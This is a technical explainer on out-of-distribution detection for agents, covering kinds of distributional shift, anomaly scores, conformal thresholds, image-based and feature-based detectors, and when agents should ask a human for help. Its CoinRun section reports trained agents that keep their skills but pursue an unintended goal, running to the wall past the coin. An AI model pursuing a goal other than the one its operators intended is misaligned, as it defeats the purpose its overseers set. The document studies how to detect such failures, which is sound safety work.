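# Out-of-distribution detection for agents: choosing what kind of shift to monitor

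## What can change around an agent

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system meets conditions that differ from those of its training. The term dates from 2017, and early work focused on image classifiers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of naming a dish. An agent is a system that acts repeatedly and whose actions affect what it meets next, such as a robot or a self-driving car. If a detector raises an alarm when an agent's surroundings become unfamiliar, a human or a backup controller can step in. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) mentions a car that parks itself at the side of the road.

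A shift is a change in the process that produces the agent's experience. The data an alarm needs depend on what has shifted.

### One step of experience

Much of the research on agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A standard practice problem is LunarLander, a small simulator documented in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page. A craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the simulator's state, made up of eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, its tilt, its rate of turn, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The simulator computes the next state and gives the agent a reward.

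The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slower and more upright. It falls by 0.3 points for every frame in which the main engine fires. The last step adds 100 points if the craft comes to rest or subtracts 100 if it crashes. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. A transition consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. An episode is a whole flight.

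In LunarLander, the state and the observation are nearly the same, but not identical. For example, when the simulator's wind setting is on, wind pushes the craft but is not one of the eight numbers that make up the observation.

### Sources of shift

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the joint probability of everything that happens in one step: the state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r. They split it into factors:

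p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor has its own mechanism, and each mechanism can change. Only the first state of an episode has a separate factor, because the dynamics generate every later state.

| Source | What it governs | A possible change in LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Where and how an episode begins | The craft starts near the left edge |
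| Observation mechanism | How a state turns into an observation | The tilt sensor reads five degrees too high |
| Policy execution | How the trained policy's output turns into a chosen action | A cheaper chip rounds the network's numbers, and close calls between engines come out differently |
| Dynamics | What follows from an action in a given state | Gravity becomes stronger |
| Reward mechanism | What a transition earns | Main-engine fuel costs 1 point per frame instead of 0.3 |

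Under this definition, a shift requires a change in at least one mechanism, not just different-looking data. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly produce new observations without a shift. If they begin to move at random, the dynamics have shifted. An agent that is still learning will also visit new states without a shift, because its policy is improving.

Some changes fall into categories that an engineer might not expect. Noise added to an action after the policy has chosen it counts as a dynamics shift, because the choice is the same and only its consequence differs. A repainted background and a camera turned by ten degrees both make the image look odd, but they are different kinds of shift. Repainting the background counts as a change of starting states, because the scene is different and the camera still maps it to pixels as before. Turning the camera changes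 the observation mechanism.

The source of a shift can also affect how much damage it does. Wibowo and colleagues cite tests from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark in which a simulated running robot lost 84% of its total reward when random noise was added to its observations. It lost 34% when noise with the same standard deviation was added to its actions, though equal standard deviations need not mean equally strong changes. Some shifts do no damage. In a driving simulator with mildly altered weather and lighting, policies trained with a method called SVEA scored 98, compared with roughly 90 in training. A shift that lowers the agent's performance or safety is a harmful shift, and an operator may care only about this kind.

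LunarLander takes no instructions. The landing pad is always at the same coordinates, and the goal exists only in the reward rule used to train the policy. Many newer robots do take instructions. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) define a task as a set of starting states, a written instruction and a test of success. Their policies read the instruction together with camera images. If the instruction changes from "put carrot on plate" to "put carrot in sink", the carrot, the camera and the physics of the arm stay the same, but success requires a different movement.

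None of the five sources describes that change well. It fits poorly under the reward mechanism because a robot at work usually receives no reward, and the instruction reaches the policy directly as an input. Agents that take instructions, including language-model agents, therefore need a sixth source, the task specification. A task shift is a change in what the agent is supposed to achieve, or in where or how it can achieve it. New wording alone is not a task shift, since "pick up carrot" requires the same movement as "pick up the carrot". The sixth source overlaps with the others. For example, moving LunarLander's pad would also change the reward rule, and Gao and colleagues include the starting states in the task.

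### Source and signal

A detector reads a stream of data, called the monitored signal, because it has no direct access to the source of a shift. The signal may be the observations, the learned features (numbers that a trained network computes internally from its input), the transitions, the rewards, or the actions compared with the task.

One source of shift can appear in several signals. Suppose LunarLander's gravity is strengthened from its default of −10 to −12, the strongest the simulator allows. The transitions change at once, because the craft gains more downward speed after the same action. The observations change some steps later, when descent speeds that were rare in training become common. The rewards may drop later still, when the craft crashes or burns more fuel, but a policy that copes well may keep them close to normal.

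A source can also change without affecting the signal. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that begins 70% of its episodes on the left and the rest on the right, with an accurate camera that shows which side it is on. Later, only 30% of episodes begin on the left, and the camera flips its image. "Left" still appears in 70% of first observations, but now it appears when the agent is on the right. The distribution of observations is the same as before, so monitoring observations alone would miss both changes. Similarly, if the operator's priorities change after deployment and the agent no longer receives rewards, no signal reflects the change.

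A detector can also raise an alarm when no source has changed. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes an agent that reaches a state it rarely encountered in training from an agent deployed where the transition function has changed. For example, an unlucky push at the start can carry the lander into a corner of the screen that training barely covered, even though every mechanism works as before. This is not a shift under the definition above, but the policy may be just as unreliable there, so an alarm would be useful. According to the same paper, detectors designed for changed transitions cannot identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of the problem.

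Tracing an alarm to its source remains an open problem, which Wibowo and colleagues leave to future work. No detector has performed best on every kind of shift, so the choice of signal matters before anyone chooses a method.

### What "semantic" means, and to whom

The literature uses conflicting names for these changes. In image classification, the input is a picture and the label is its class. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Semantic shift usually means that new classes appear, which is how *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it. Yang and colleagues call the detection of these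 two shifts sensory and semantic anomaly detection, respectively.

Although reinforcement learning has no labels, Nasvytis and colleagues adapted the pair of terms to it. They use "sensory anomaly" for a change to the agent's observations that leaves the environment's dynamics alone, and "semantic anomaly" for a change to the transition function. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms the same way, with wind and gravity as its semantic examples. The analogy is loose, because stronger gravity introduces no new class, and a reader who comes from image work would hardly guess that it counts as semantic.

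In work on robots that follow instructions, "semantic" has a third meaning. Gao and colleagues call a change semantic whenever the instruction differs, even if only in its wording. "Dynamics" is also ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) uses it to cover faults in observations as well as changed physics.

Plainer terms avoid most of this confusion. An observation shift is a change in what the agent senses while the world behaves as before. It covers the sensory anomaly and, roughly, the covariate shift of image work, and is a little wider than a change in the observation mechanism. For example, Hodge and colleagues count a move from day to night as a sensory shift, whereas the five-source scheme groups lighting fixed at the start of an episode with the starting states. A dynamics shift is a change in what follows from an action in a given state, which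 reinforcement learning calls a semantic anomaly. A new class of object does not correspond exactly to either shift. It may only look strange to the agent, but if it also rolls, breaks or blocks the way, the dynamics change too.

### From normal data to an alarm

The builder of a detector first collects normal data by running the trained policy under training conditions. The builder then uses these runs to fit a rule that gives every new step an anomaly score, a number meant to rise as the data look less like the normal runs. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

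One of the oldest scores is the Mahalanobis distance. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of such detectors, use it in this form:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

x is the list of numbers under test, μ is the mean of the normal data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of that data, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The small term λI keeps the inversion stable when Σ is nearly singular. The same formula works whether x holds a state, a state with an action, or a whole transition.

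Including the covariance lets the score detect unusual combinations of values that are ordinary on their own. In normal flights, a lander to the right of the pad is usually moving left. Suppose its horizontal position and horizontal velocity, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of −0.8. With λ at zero, a craft one unit to the right and moving left at one unit scores about 1.1. A craft in the same position but moving right at one unit scores 10, although each value alone is just as ordinary. The method works best when the normal data form a roughly elliptical cloud, which LunarLander's two leg-contact numbers do not, because they are always 0 or 1.

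Conformal prediction is a principled way to set the threshold, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how to do it for outlier detection. The method scores n fresh normal cases and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a tolerable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 normal scores and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, since 100 × 0.95 = 95. A new normal case is equally likely to score in any of the 100 gaps below, between and above the 99 existing scores, and only five of those gaps lie above the threshold. For the same reason, the method can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1% with 99 scores. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule to set the OOD threshold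 of a robot safety filter.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 scores per set, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a useless score with a conformal threshold still meets the 5% target but misses nearly every shift.

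The false-alarm guarantee is based on the assumption that new normal data and the calibration data come independently from the same distribution. If the detector is calibrated on morning images and run in the afternoon, the guarantee no longer applies. Successive steps of a flight also depend on one another, so an agent's data can violate the assumption even when nothing has shifted. In addition, a 5% false-alarm rate per step means an average of 25 false alarms in a normal flight of 500 steps. One remedy is to calibrate on only the highest score from each of 99 normal flights, so that the 5% rate applies to whole flights.

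### Measuring the errors

Researchers mostly report three measures of a detector's quality, and one example can illustrate all three. Suppose the detector gives four normal steps scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Gravity changes at step 100, and the four steps starting there get scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the abnormal step scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs (the abnormal scores 4 and 5 are both below the normal score 6), so the AUROC is 0.875.

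The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm. It depends on the threshold, and is zero at 6.5 and one in four at 3.5. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the shift and the first alarm. With the threshold at 6.5, the first alarm comes at step 102, a delay of two steps. At 3.5, it comes immediately. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ considerably in both false-positive rate and detection delay.

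An agent's observations can change over time even when nothing is wrong. In a normal LunarLander flight, the craft starts high and ends low, so a detector's scores may drift upward. If an experimenter compares late abnormal steps with early normal ones, they may mistake a difference that only reflects the time for successful detection. Mittag and colleagues therefore use a matched-time comparison, in which they compare the scores of an abnormal flight with those of a normal flight at the same steps.

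### Why an agent differs from an image classifier

Mittag and colleagues stress that an agent's policy helps produce its own future inputs, because every action alters the state that follows. An image classifier, by contrast, has no influence on the next picture it receives. This feedback can turn a modest change in one mechanism into a large change in the observations. Under stronger gravity, for example, the lander sinks faster, the policy responds with more main-engine thrust, and the craft reaches combinations of height, speed and tilt that no training flight contained. Feedback can also make the change in observations smaller. A policy that corrects well for a side wind keeps the craft's position close to normal, so the wind's effect appears mainly in which engines fire and how the craft responds to them.

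The kind of change affects how people can test a detector. To imitate a noisy sensor, an experimenter can often add noise to a recorded flight. A jammed engine would change the rest of the flight, so the experimenter has to run the simulator again with the fault in place. Hodge and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning, "out of distribution" concerns the agent's interactions with its environment. They add that there are no labels to serve as ground truth, and that it may take a sequence of inputs to establish what state the system is in.

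An agent's actions can also help a detector. Mirroring the camera does not change the distribution of first observations, but once the agent moves left and the image shows it moving right, any detector that takes both actions and observations as input can detect the fault.

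## Camera images: a vehicle in unfamiliar surroundings

The most direct signal to monitor is the observation itself. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) monitored the camera images of a small robot car. One neural network predicted collisions from the images, and a second measured how closely each image resembled the training images. When an image was unfamiliar, the car ignored the prediction and drove cautiously.

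### A fast predictor and a slow fallback

The predictor was meant to let the robot drive faster. In an unknown building, a conventional planner keeps the robot slow by restricting it to the part of the map that its sensors have already covered. Richter's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, replaced that restriction with a learned estimate of the probability that an action will end in a collision, even if the action extends beyond what the robot can see. Richter and Vega-Brown found that a robot using an earlier planner of this type navigated 80% faster than one using a planner constrained to guarantee safety, in types of environment for which they had dense training data. The 2017 car estimated the probability from raw camera images, because appearance gives information about places too distant for the robot to measure their geometry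 reliably.

Neural networks can give erratic answers on images unlike their training data. Richter and Roy doubted that the usual uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement among several networks, would be accurate on such images, so they tested separately whether an image was familiar. In familiar types of environment, their car drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In new ones, it reverted to cautious behaviour while it collected more images, which it labelled automatically. Retraining on these images widened the range of familiar environments, so the car could start with no training.

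### Reconstruction error

The familiarity test used an autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder f compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder g tries to rebuild the image from that list. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the image and its rebuilt version y = g(f(x)), over all K pixels:

error(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²

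Because the list is much shorter than the image, the autoencoder can't just copy its input. Training makes the error small on the training images, so the two networks learn what those images have in common. In a hallway, that might be the line where the floor meets the wall. An image with a different structure should come out blurred or wrong, with a large error.

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) report in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* that Richter and Roy set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. The false alarm rate is probably above 1%, because an autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images slightly better than new images of the same hallway. A conformal threshold, calculated from images not used in training, would avoid that bias.

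Richter and Roy also tested the method on handwritten digits. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang reproduced that experiment in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021). Their autoencoder compressed images of 784 pixels through three layers of 50 units each. After training on 30,000 images of digits, it separated 100 digits from 100 letters without a mistake.

### Why images were a sound choice

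The collision predictor's only information about the surroundings came from the image, so an unfamiliar image was a direct reason to distrust its prediction. The detector didn't need to identify what had changed. It would have missed a change that didn't affect the images, such as worn tyres that lengthened the braking distance, but it was designed for new places.

The safe fallback also limited the harm from false alarms. If false alarms covered a fifth of a familiar route and the car switched between its two speeds instantly, its average speed would still be about 36% above the baseline, compared with 50% without false alarms. The same error rate could be unacceptable for a car on a motorway or a drone with no safe way to stop.

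The hallway setting also helped pixel error work. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy acknowledged that their environment was highly structured and that pixel error would not work well where the training images varied more, as in real driving.

### Small obstacles and harmless changes

Reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, whatever it shows. In an image of 60 by 160 pixels, the size that Chen and colleagues used, suppose an unfamiliar obstacle covers 96 pixels, or 1% of the image. If the autoencoder gets the brightness of each of those pixels wrong by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, this adds 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the error. A slight change in lighting that puts every pixel off by 0.05 adds the same amount, so a threshold low enough to catch the obstacle would also catch the change in lighting.

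Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with a real photograph. They brightened one copy and added random noise to another. The two copies had almost the same squared error relative to the original (90.6 and 91.7). Structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images, was 0.98 for the brightened copy and 0.64 for the noisy one.

They then trained an autoencoder with this measure on masks instead of photographs. The masks showed which pixels had most influenced a network that predicted steering angles, so clouds and shop signs were mostly absent. After training on footage of public roads, the detector flagged all 500 test images from an indoor track. However, an indoor track is easy to distinguish from public roads, and the mask comes from the network whose reliability is in doubt. If the steering network doesn't respond to an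 unfamiliar obstacle, the obstacle may be missing from the mask.

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an image alarm contributes to safety. The data came from a remote-controlled car, with 53,018 short stretches of driving in one building for training and 29,138 in another for testing. The image alarm was based on a variational autoencoder, which gives an approximate likelihood for each image. An alarm handed control to a human, who was assumed to prevent any crash. With the threshold set so that the car drove itself half the time, the image alarm averted 23.6% of crashes, while the collision predictor with no familiarity test averted 85.3%.

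An alarm that went off at random half the time would avert roughly half the crashes, so the image alarm was worse than chance. This is possibly because a wall often fills the camera's view just before a crash, and image models tend to give plain images a high likelihood, but McAllister and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their comparison is also a harder test of the signal than Richter and Roy's use of it, because Richter and Roy's car could have driven cautiously through the whole second building. But the car would have had to detect that the building was new, and the likelihoods of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably.

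McAllister and colleagues proposed checking whether an unfamiliar image makes the collision prediction uncertain. Their system encodes the image, decodes it into several versions that resemble the training data, and passes these to several collision predictors. If the ceiling is black instead of white, the versions may differ in colour but should lead to the same prediction. In simulation, unfamiliar traffic cones made the predictions uncertain, as intended. On the real car's data, the system averted 91.4% of crashes when the car drove itself half the time. The same predictors averted 89.6% without the decoded versions, so most of the gain over a single predictor came from using several. When the car drove itself 90% of the time, adding the decoded versions slightly lowered the share of crashes averted, from 65.2% to 64.0%.

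### Unfamiliar images that reconstruct well

An autoencoder can also fail in the opposite direction, by accurately reconstructing an input that is far from the training data. Suppose the normal data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the encoder can keep only one number. It does best by recording the position along the diagonal. The decoder then reconstructs the distant point (100, 100) perfectly but makes an error on (2, 3), which is close to the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) extends this analysis from linear to non-linear autoencoders and shows that they too can have zero error far from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance would flag (100, 100) because it is far from the mean, and *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) combines this distance with the reconstruction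 error.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls the problem outlier reconstruction. It arises because training rewards the autoencoder only for reconstructing normal data well and doesn't require it to reconstruct other data badly. Mittag and colleagues therefore warn against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is wrong.

Rausch and colleagues demonstrated the problem by leaving 2, 3 and 5 out of the training data in the digit experiment and then testing the autoencoder on them. It failed to flag 83% of these digits, though it still flagged the letters. The strokes of a 3 are evidently close enough to those of an 8 or a 9 for the autoencoder to rebuild them. A tighter bottleneck of seven numbers, together with other changes to the layers, reduced the misses to 8%, but the researchers chose that layout by experimenting on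 the same task. A vehicle faces the same problem when a familiar street differs in one decisive way. Rausch and colleagues give the example of two similar images of a zebra crossing, where the car must stop in one and may continue in the other.

### When foreign images look more probable

Another approach is to estimate the probability density of images directly and raise an alarm when the density is low. A normalizing flow does this with an invertible network f, which converts an image x into a list of numbers z that follows a simple bell-shaped distribution:

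p(x) = p(z) · |det ∂f/∂x|, where z = f(x)

The determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on one set of images and tested it on another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower number means a more probable image.

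| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the model gave the foreign images a higher likelihood than images like those it was trained on. For CIFAR-10, the gap was about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of density model showed the same pattern, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, as expected.

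Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to simple statistics. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. For a simplified Glow whose determinant is the same for every image, they derived an approximate difference in log-likelihood between house numbers and CIFAR-10:

difference ≈ (12.3·α₁² + 6.5·α₂² + 14.5·α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers show how much more CIFAR-10 varies in each colour channel. The α terms depend on the trained network, and σ² is the variance of the bell-shaped distribution. Squares can't be negative, so the formula gives images of house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the network has learned. Moving an image's pixels towards grey raised its likelihood, as the formula predicts.

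High density is a poor test of familiarity, partly because of the geometry of high-dimensional data. A bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 independent numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains, is densest at the centre. Yet almost every sample lies about 55 standard deviations from the centre, because the small deviations in all 3,072 directions add up. An input near the centre therefore has a high density but is unlike anything in the training data. Typicality tests address this by flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

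A related explanation is that plain images compress well, whatever they show. The CIFAR-10 model could encode images of a single uniform colour in just 0.589 bits per dimension. A robot with a likelihood alarm of this kind might rate the image from a covered lens as more familiar than its own training images.

### Adding the robot's own state

Learned collision predictors are still in use. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes a drone that estimates the chance of collision for a fixed set of possible movements and averages the estimates of several networks. Averaging makes the estimates steadier but doesn't test whether the image resembles the training images.

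For robot arms, *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses a robot-conditioned normalizing flow built on Glow. A segmentation program called SAM2 outlines the objects involved in the task, and the detector takes as input the positions of points on those objects over a short window of time, rather than whole images. This largely excludes walls and lighting, so they can't outweigh a small object.

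The flow then estimates p(x | s, τ), the density of the object points x given the robot's state s and the task τ. The state consists of the arm's joint positions, the gripper and the arm's pose. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of this density. Conditioning matters because the same object position can be normal at one moment and abnormal at another. For example, a cup standing still on a table is normal while the arm approaches it, but if it is still there after the arm has reached it and lifted away, the grasp has failed.

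Zhou and colleagues trained the detector on 50 successful demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks, then introduced three faults. In the first, the gripper stayed open when it should have closed. In the second, they set the gripper's friction to zero so that the object slipped, a dynamics shift that shows in the object's motion. In the third, the arm carried a book towards the wrong compartment. The table gives the AUROC for each fault and includes FailDetect and GPT-5 for comparison. FailDetect is an earlier detector that combines image features with the robot's state, and GPT-5 is OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2025.

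| Detector | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| RC-NF without robot state | 0.633 | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.715 |
| RC-NF without task | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.814 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| FailDetect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

Removing the robot's state hurt detection most when the gripper stayed open, because that fault leaves the object where it was. Removing the task hurt detection most when the book went to the wrong compartment, because that movement is abnormal only in relation to the instruction.

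These scores may be somewhat too high. Zhou and colleagues labelled the steps before each fault as normal and those after it as abnormal, so the test compares late steps with early ones. They reduced this problem by training the detector to keep its scores steady throughout a successful run, but comparing faulty and successful runs at the same time steps would be more convincing. The weakness of density models also remains. When they removed the part of the network that tracks how the objects move relative to one another, the AUROC for the wrong compartment fell to 0.102, meaning that the detector rated the faulty movement as more normal than the correct one in about 90% of comparisons.

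In tests on a real robot arm, the detector ran on a consumer graphics card and responded within 100 milliseconds. In one test, a drawer closed while the arm was carrying a ball towards it. Without the detector, the arm's policy, a model called π0, carried on and failed. With the detector, the arm paused and requested a new plan from a human or a planning program. When the ball was back on the table, the arm returned to its starting position and tried again.

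Because RC-NF uses only the points on the task's objects, a person's hand near the arm should not change its score until the hand covers or moves one of those objects. A detector that uses the whole scene can respond sooner. *ILeSiA* (2024) describes a robot monitor that compresses the full camera image and measures how far the result lies from known safe examples. Its risk score rose as soon as a hand appeared. However, when the compressed image contained more than 16 numbers, the monitor's uncertainty was high for every image, even those that closely resembled its training data.

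## Learned features: the CoinRun agent and the moved coin

A detector can also use a network's learned features as input instead of the image. Training favours features that help the network choose actions, so repainting a wall should barely change them. But the features may also leave out something that didn't affect the agent's choices in training and later begins to matter. Researchers have studied this case closely in a video game called CoinRun.

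### Running right instead of fetching the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past chasms, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random, but it always puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image.

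Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead. In the training levels, running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor pursuing the coin over running right.

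Moving the coin is a task shift because it changes where the agent can complete its task. The reward rule, the physics and the camera stay the same.

The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test what the actor had learned. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had evidently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to positions next to the wall.

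Even such an agent often gets the coin, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, reports that a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent collects the coin in passing, did so in 55.50%. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind the agent.

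### Deciding when to ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024) studied which signal should make such an agent ask for help. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step of a test level, the expert chose the action when a detector signaled that the first agent should ask for help. They ran the detection methods on 1,000 test levels and compared how often the agent got the coin at equal rates of asking, since the cost of a supervisor's time varies between uses.

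Five of their detectors measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The network gives each action i a number ℓᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The agent then draws its action at random according to these probabilities.

| Measure | The agent asks for help when |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | the most likely action has a low probability |
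| Maximum logit | the highest logit is low |
| Sampled probability | the action actually drawn has a low probability |
| Sampled logit | the action actually drawn has a low logit |
| Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ | the probabilities are spread over many actions |

Using natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.39 when three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and about 1.10 when they are equally likely. Entropy, the probability of the sampled action and the maximum logit can disagree. In the first case, the agent samples one of the two unlikely actions in a tenth of steps, and the sampled action's probability is then only 0.05, although the agent clearly prefers another action. Adding 5 to every logit raises the maximum logit but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

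The other two detectors used Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a method that Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a separate network φ, with weights W, to map normal inputs close to a fixed point c. In its simpler form, training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance of the n training inputs from c. The second term penalises large weights in each layer l, and λ sets its strength. After training, the anomaly score of a new input x is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². A network that mapped every input to c would minimise the first term, but it would detect nothing because every input would score zero. To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues chose c before training and removed the constant terms from the network's layers.

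Trinh and colleagues trained one Deep SVDD detector on the raw images from ordinary levels and another on the agent's features for those images, taken from the last layer before the logits. They expected a coin in the middle of a level to raise the anomaly score as soon as it appeared.

### Random requests did as well

The agent got the coin more often with each of the seven methods than without help. The five action measures performed about equally well. Deep SVDD on raw images did only slightly better, perhaps because the coin covers few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Deep SVDD did clearly better on features than on images.

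However, Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. This agent clearly beat the action measures and roughly matched both versions of Deep SVDD. Similarly, McAllister and colleagues' image alarm averted fewer crashes than random alarms would have. In both experiments, a poorly timed alarm would have looked useful if compared only with no alarm. YRC-Bench, a later benchmark, tests requests for help in more environments.

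The action measures triggered most of their requests at the far right wall and rarely when the agent met the coin. A wall without a coin is unfamiliar because the two always appeared together in training, but by the time the agent reaches the wall, it has already run past the coin. For example, if an agent reaches the wall after 200 steps, jumps against it for another 800, and asks for help in 10% of steps, it makes 100 requests. With random timing, about 20 of them come before the wall, while a detector that responds only to the bare wall makes none there. Late requests are also less useful because the expert controls only one step at a time. The expert may move the agent left towards the coin, but the agent then moves right again on the next step.

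The alarm rates are further evidence that the action measures barely detected the shift. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. A threshold that would trigger help requests in 20% of ordinary steps also triggered them in about 20% of test steps, and the rates were similarly close at other percentiles. Equal alarm rates at every threshold mean an AUROC of about 0.5 for distinguishing test levels from ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the expert's help changes the course of a test level.

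Deep SVDD on features triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the coin's appearance. The method therefore probably outperformed the action measures because its requests came earlier, as the random method's did, and not because it detected the moved coin.

### Uncertainty about actions and values

Action uncertainty had already given mixed results in CoinRun. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained each agent on four levels and used its policy's entropy to distinguish images of those levels from images of new ones. The new levels differed in layout and appearance, but the coin stayed at the far right. The detection test used only the 8 of 40 agents that reached the maximum reward.

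Entropy from the fully trained agents had a median AUROC of 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 of an autoencoder. Individual agents ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. The median rose to 0.74 when Sedlmeier and colleagues took entropy from a copy of each network saved after the first of 150 training updates. They suggest, but did not test, that the early network computes general features of the image and that further training concentrates on features relevant to reward, which may be less useful for detection. A network has hardly begun to learn the game after one update, so its entropy is unlikely to reflect a skilled agent's uncertainty about which action to take.

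An agent can also be uncertain about how much reward to expect. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a small grid to walk from the left half to a target in the right half, then swapped the two sides. One of their networks had ten outputs, each trained on a different random part of the data, and they used the variance among the ten estimates as the anomaly score. The variance is 0 if all ten predict a value of 80, and 400 if five predict 60 and five predict 100.

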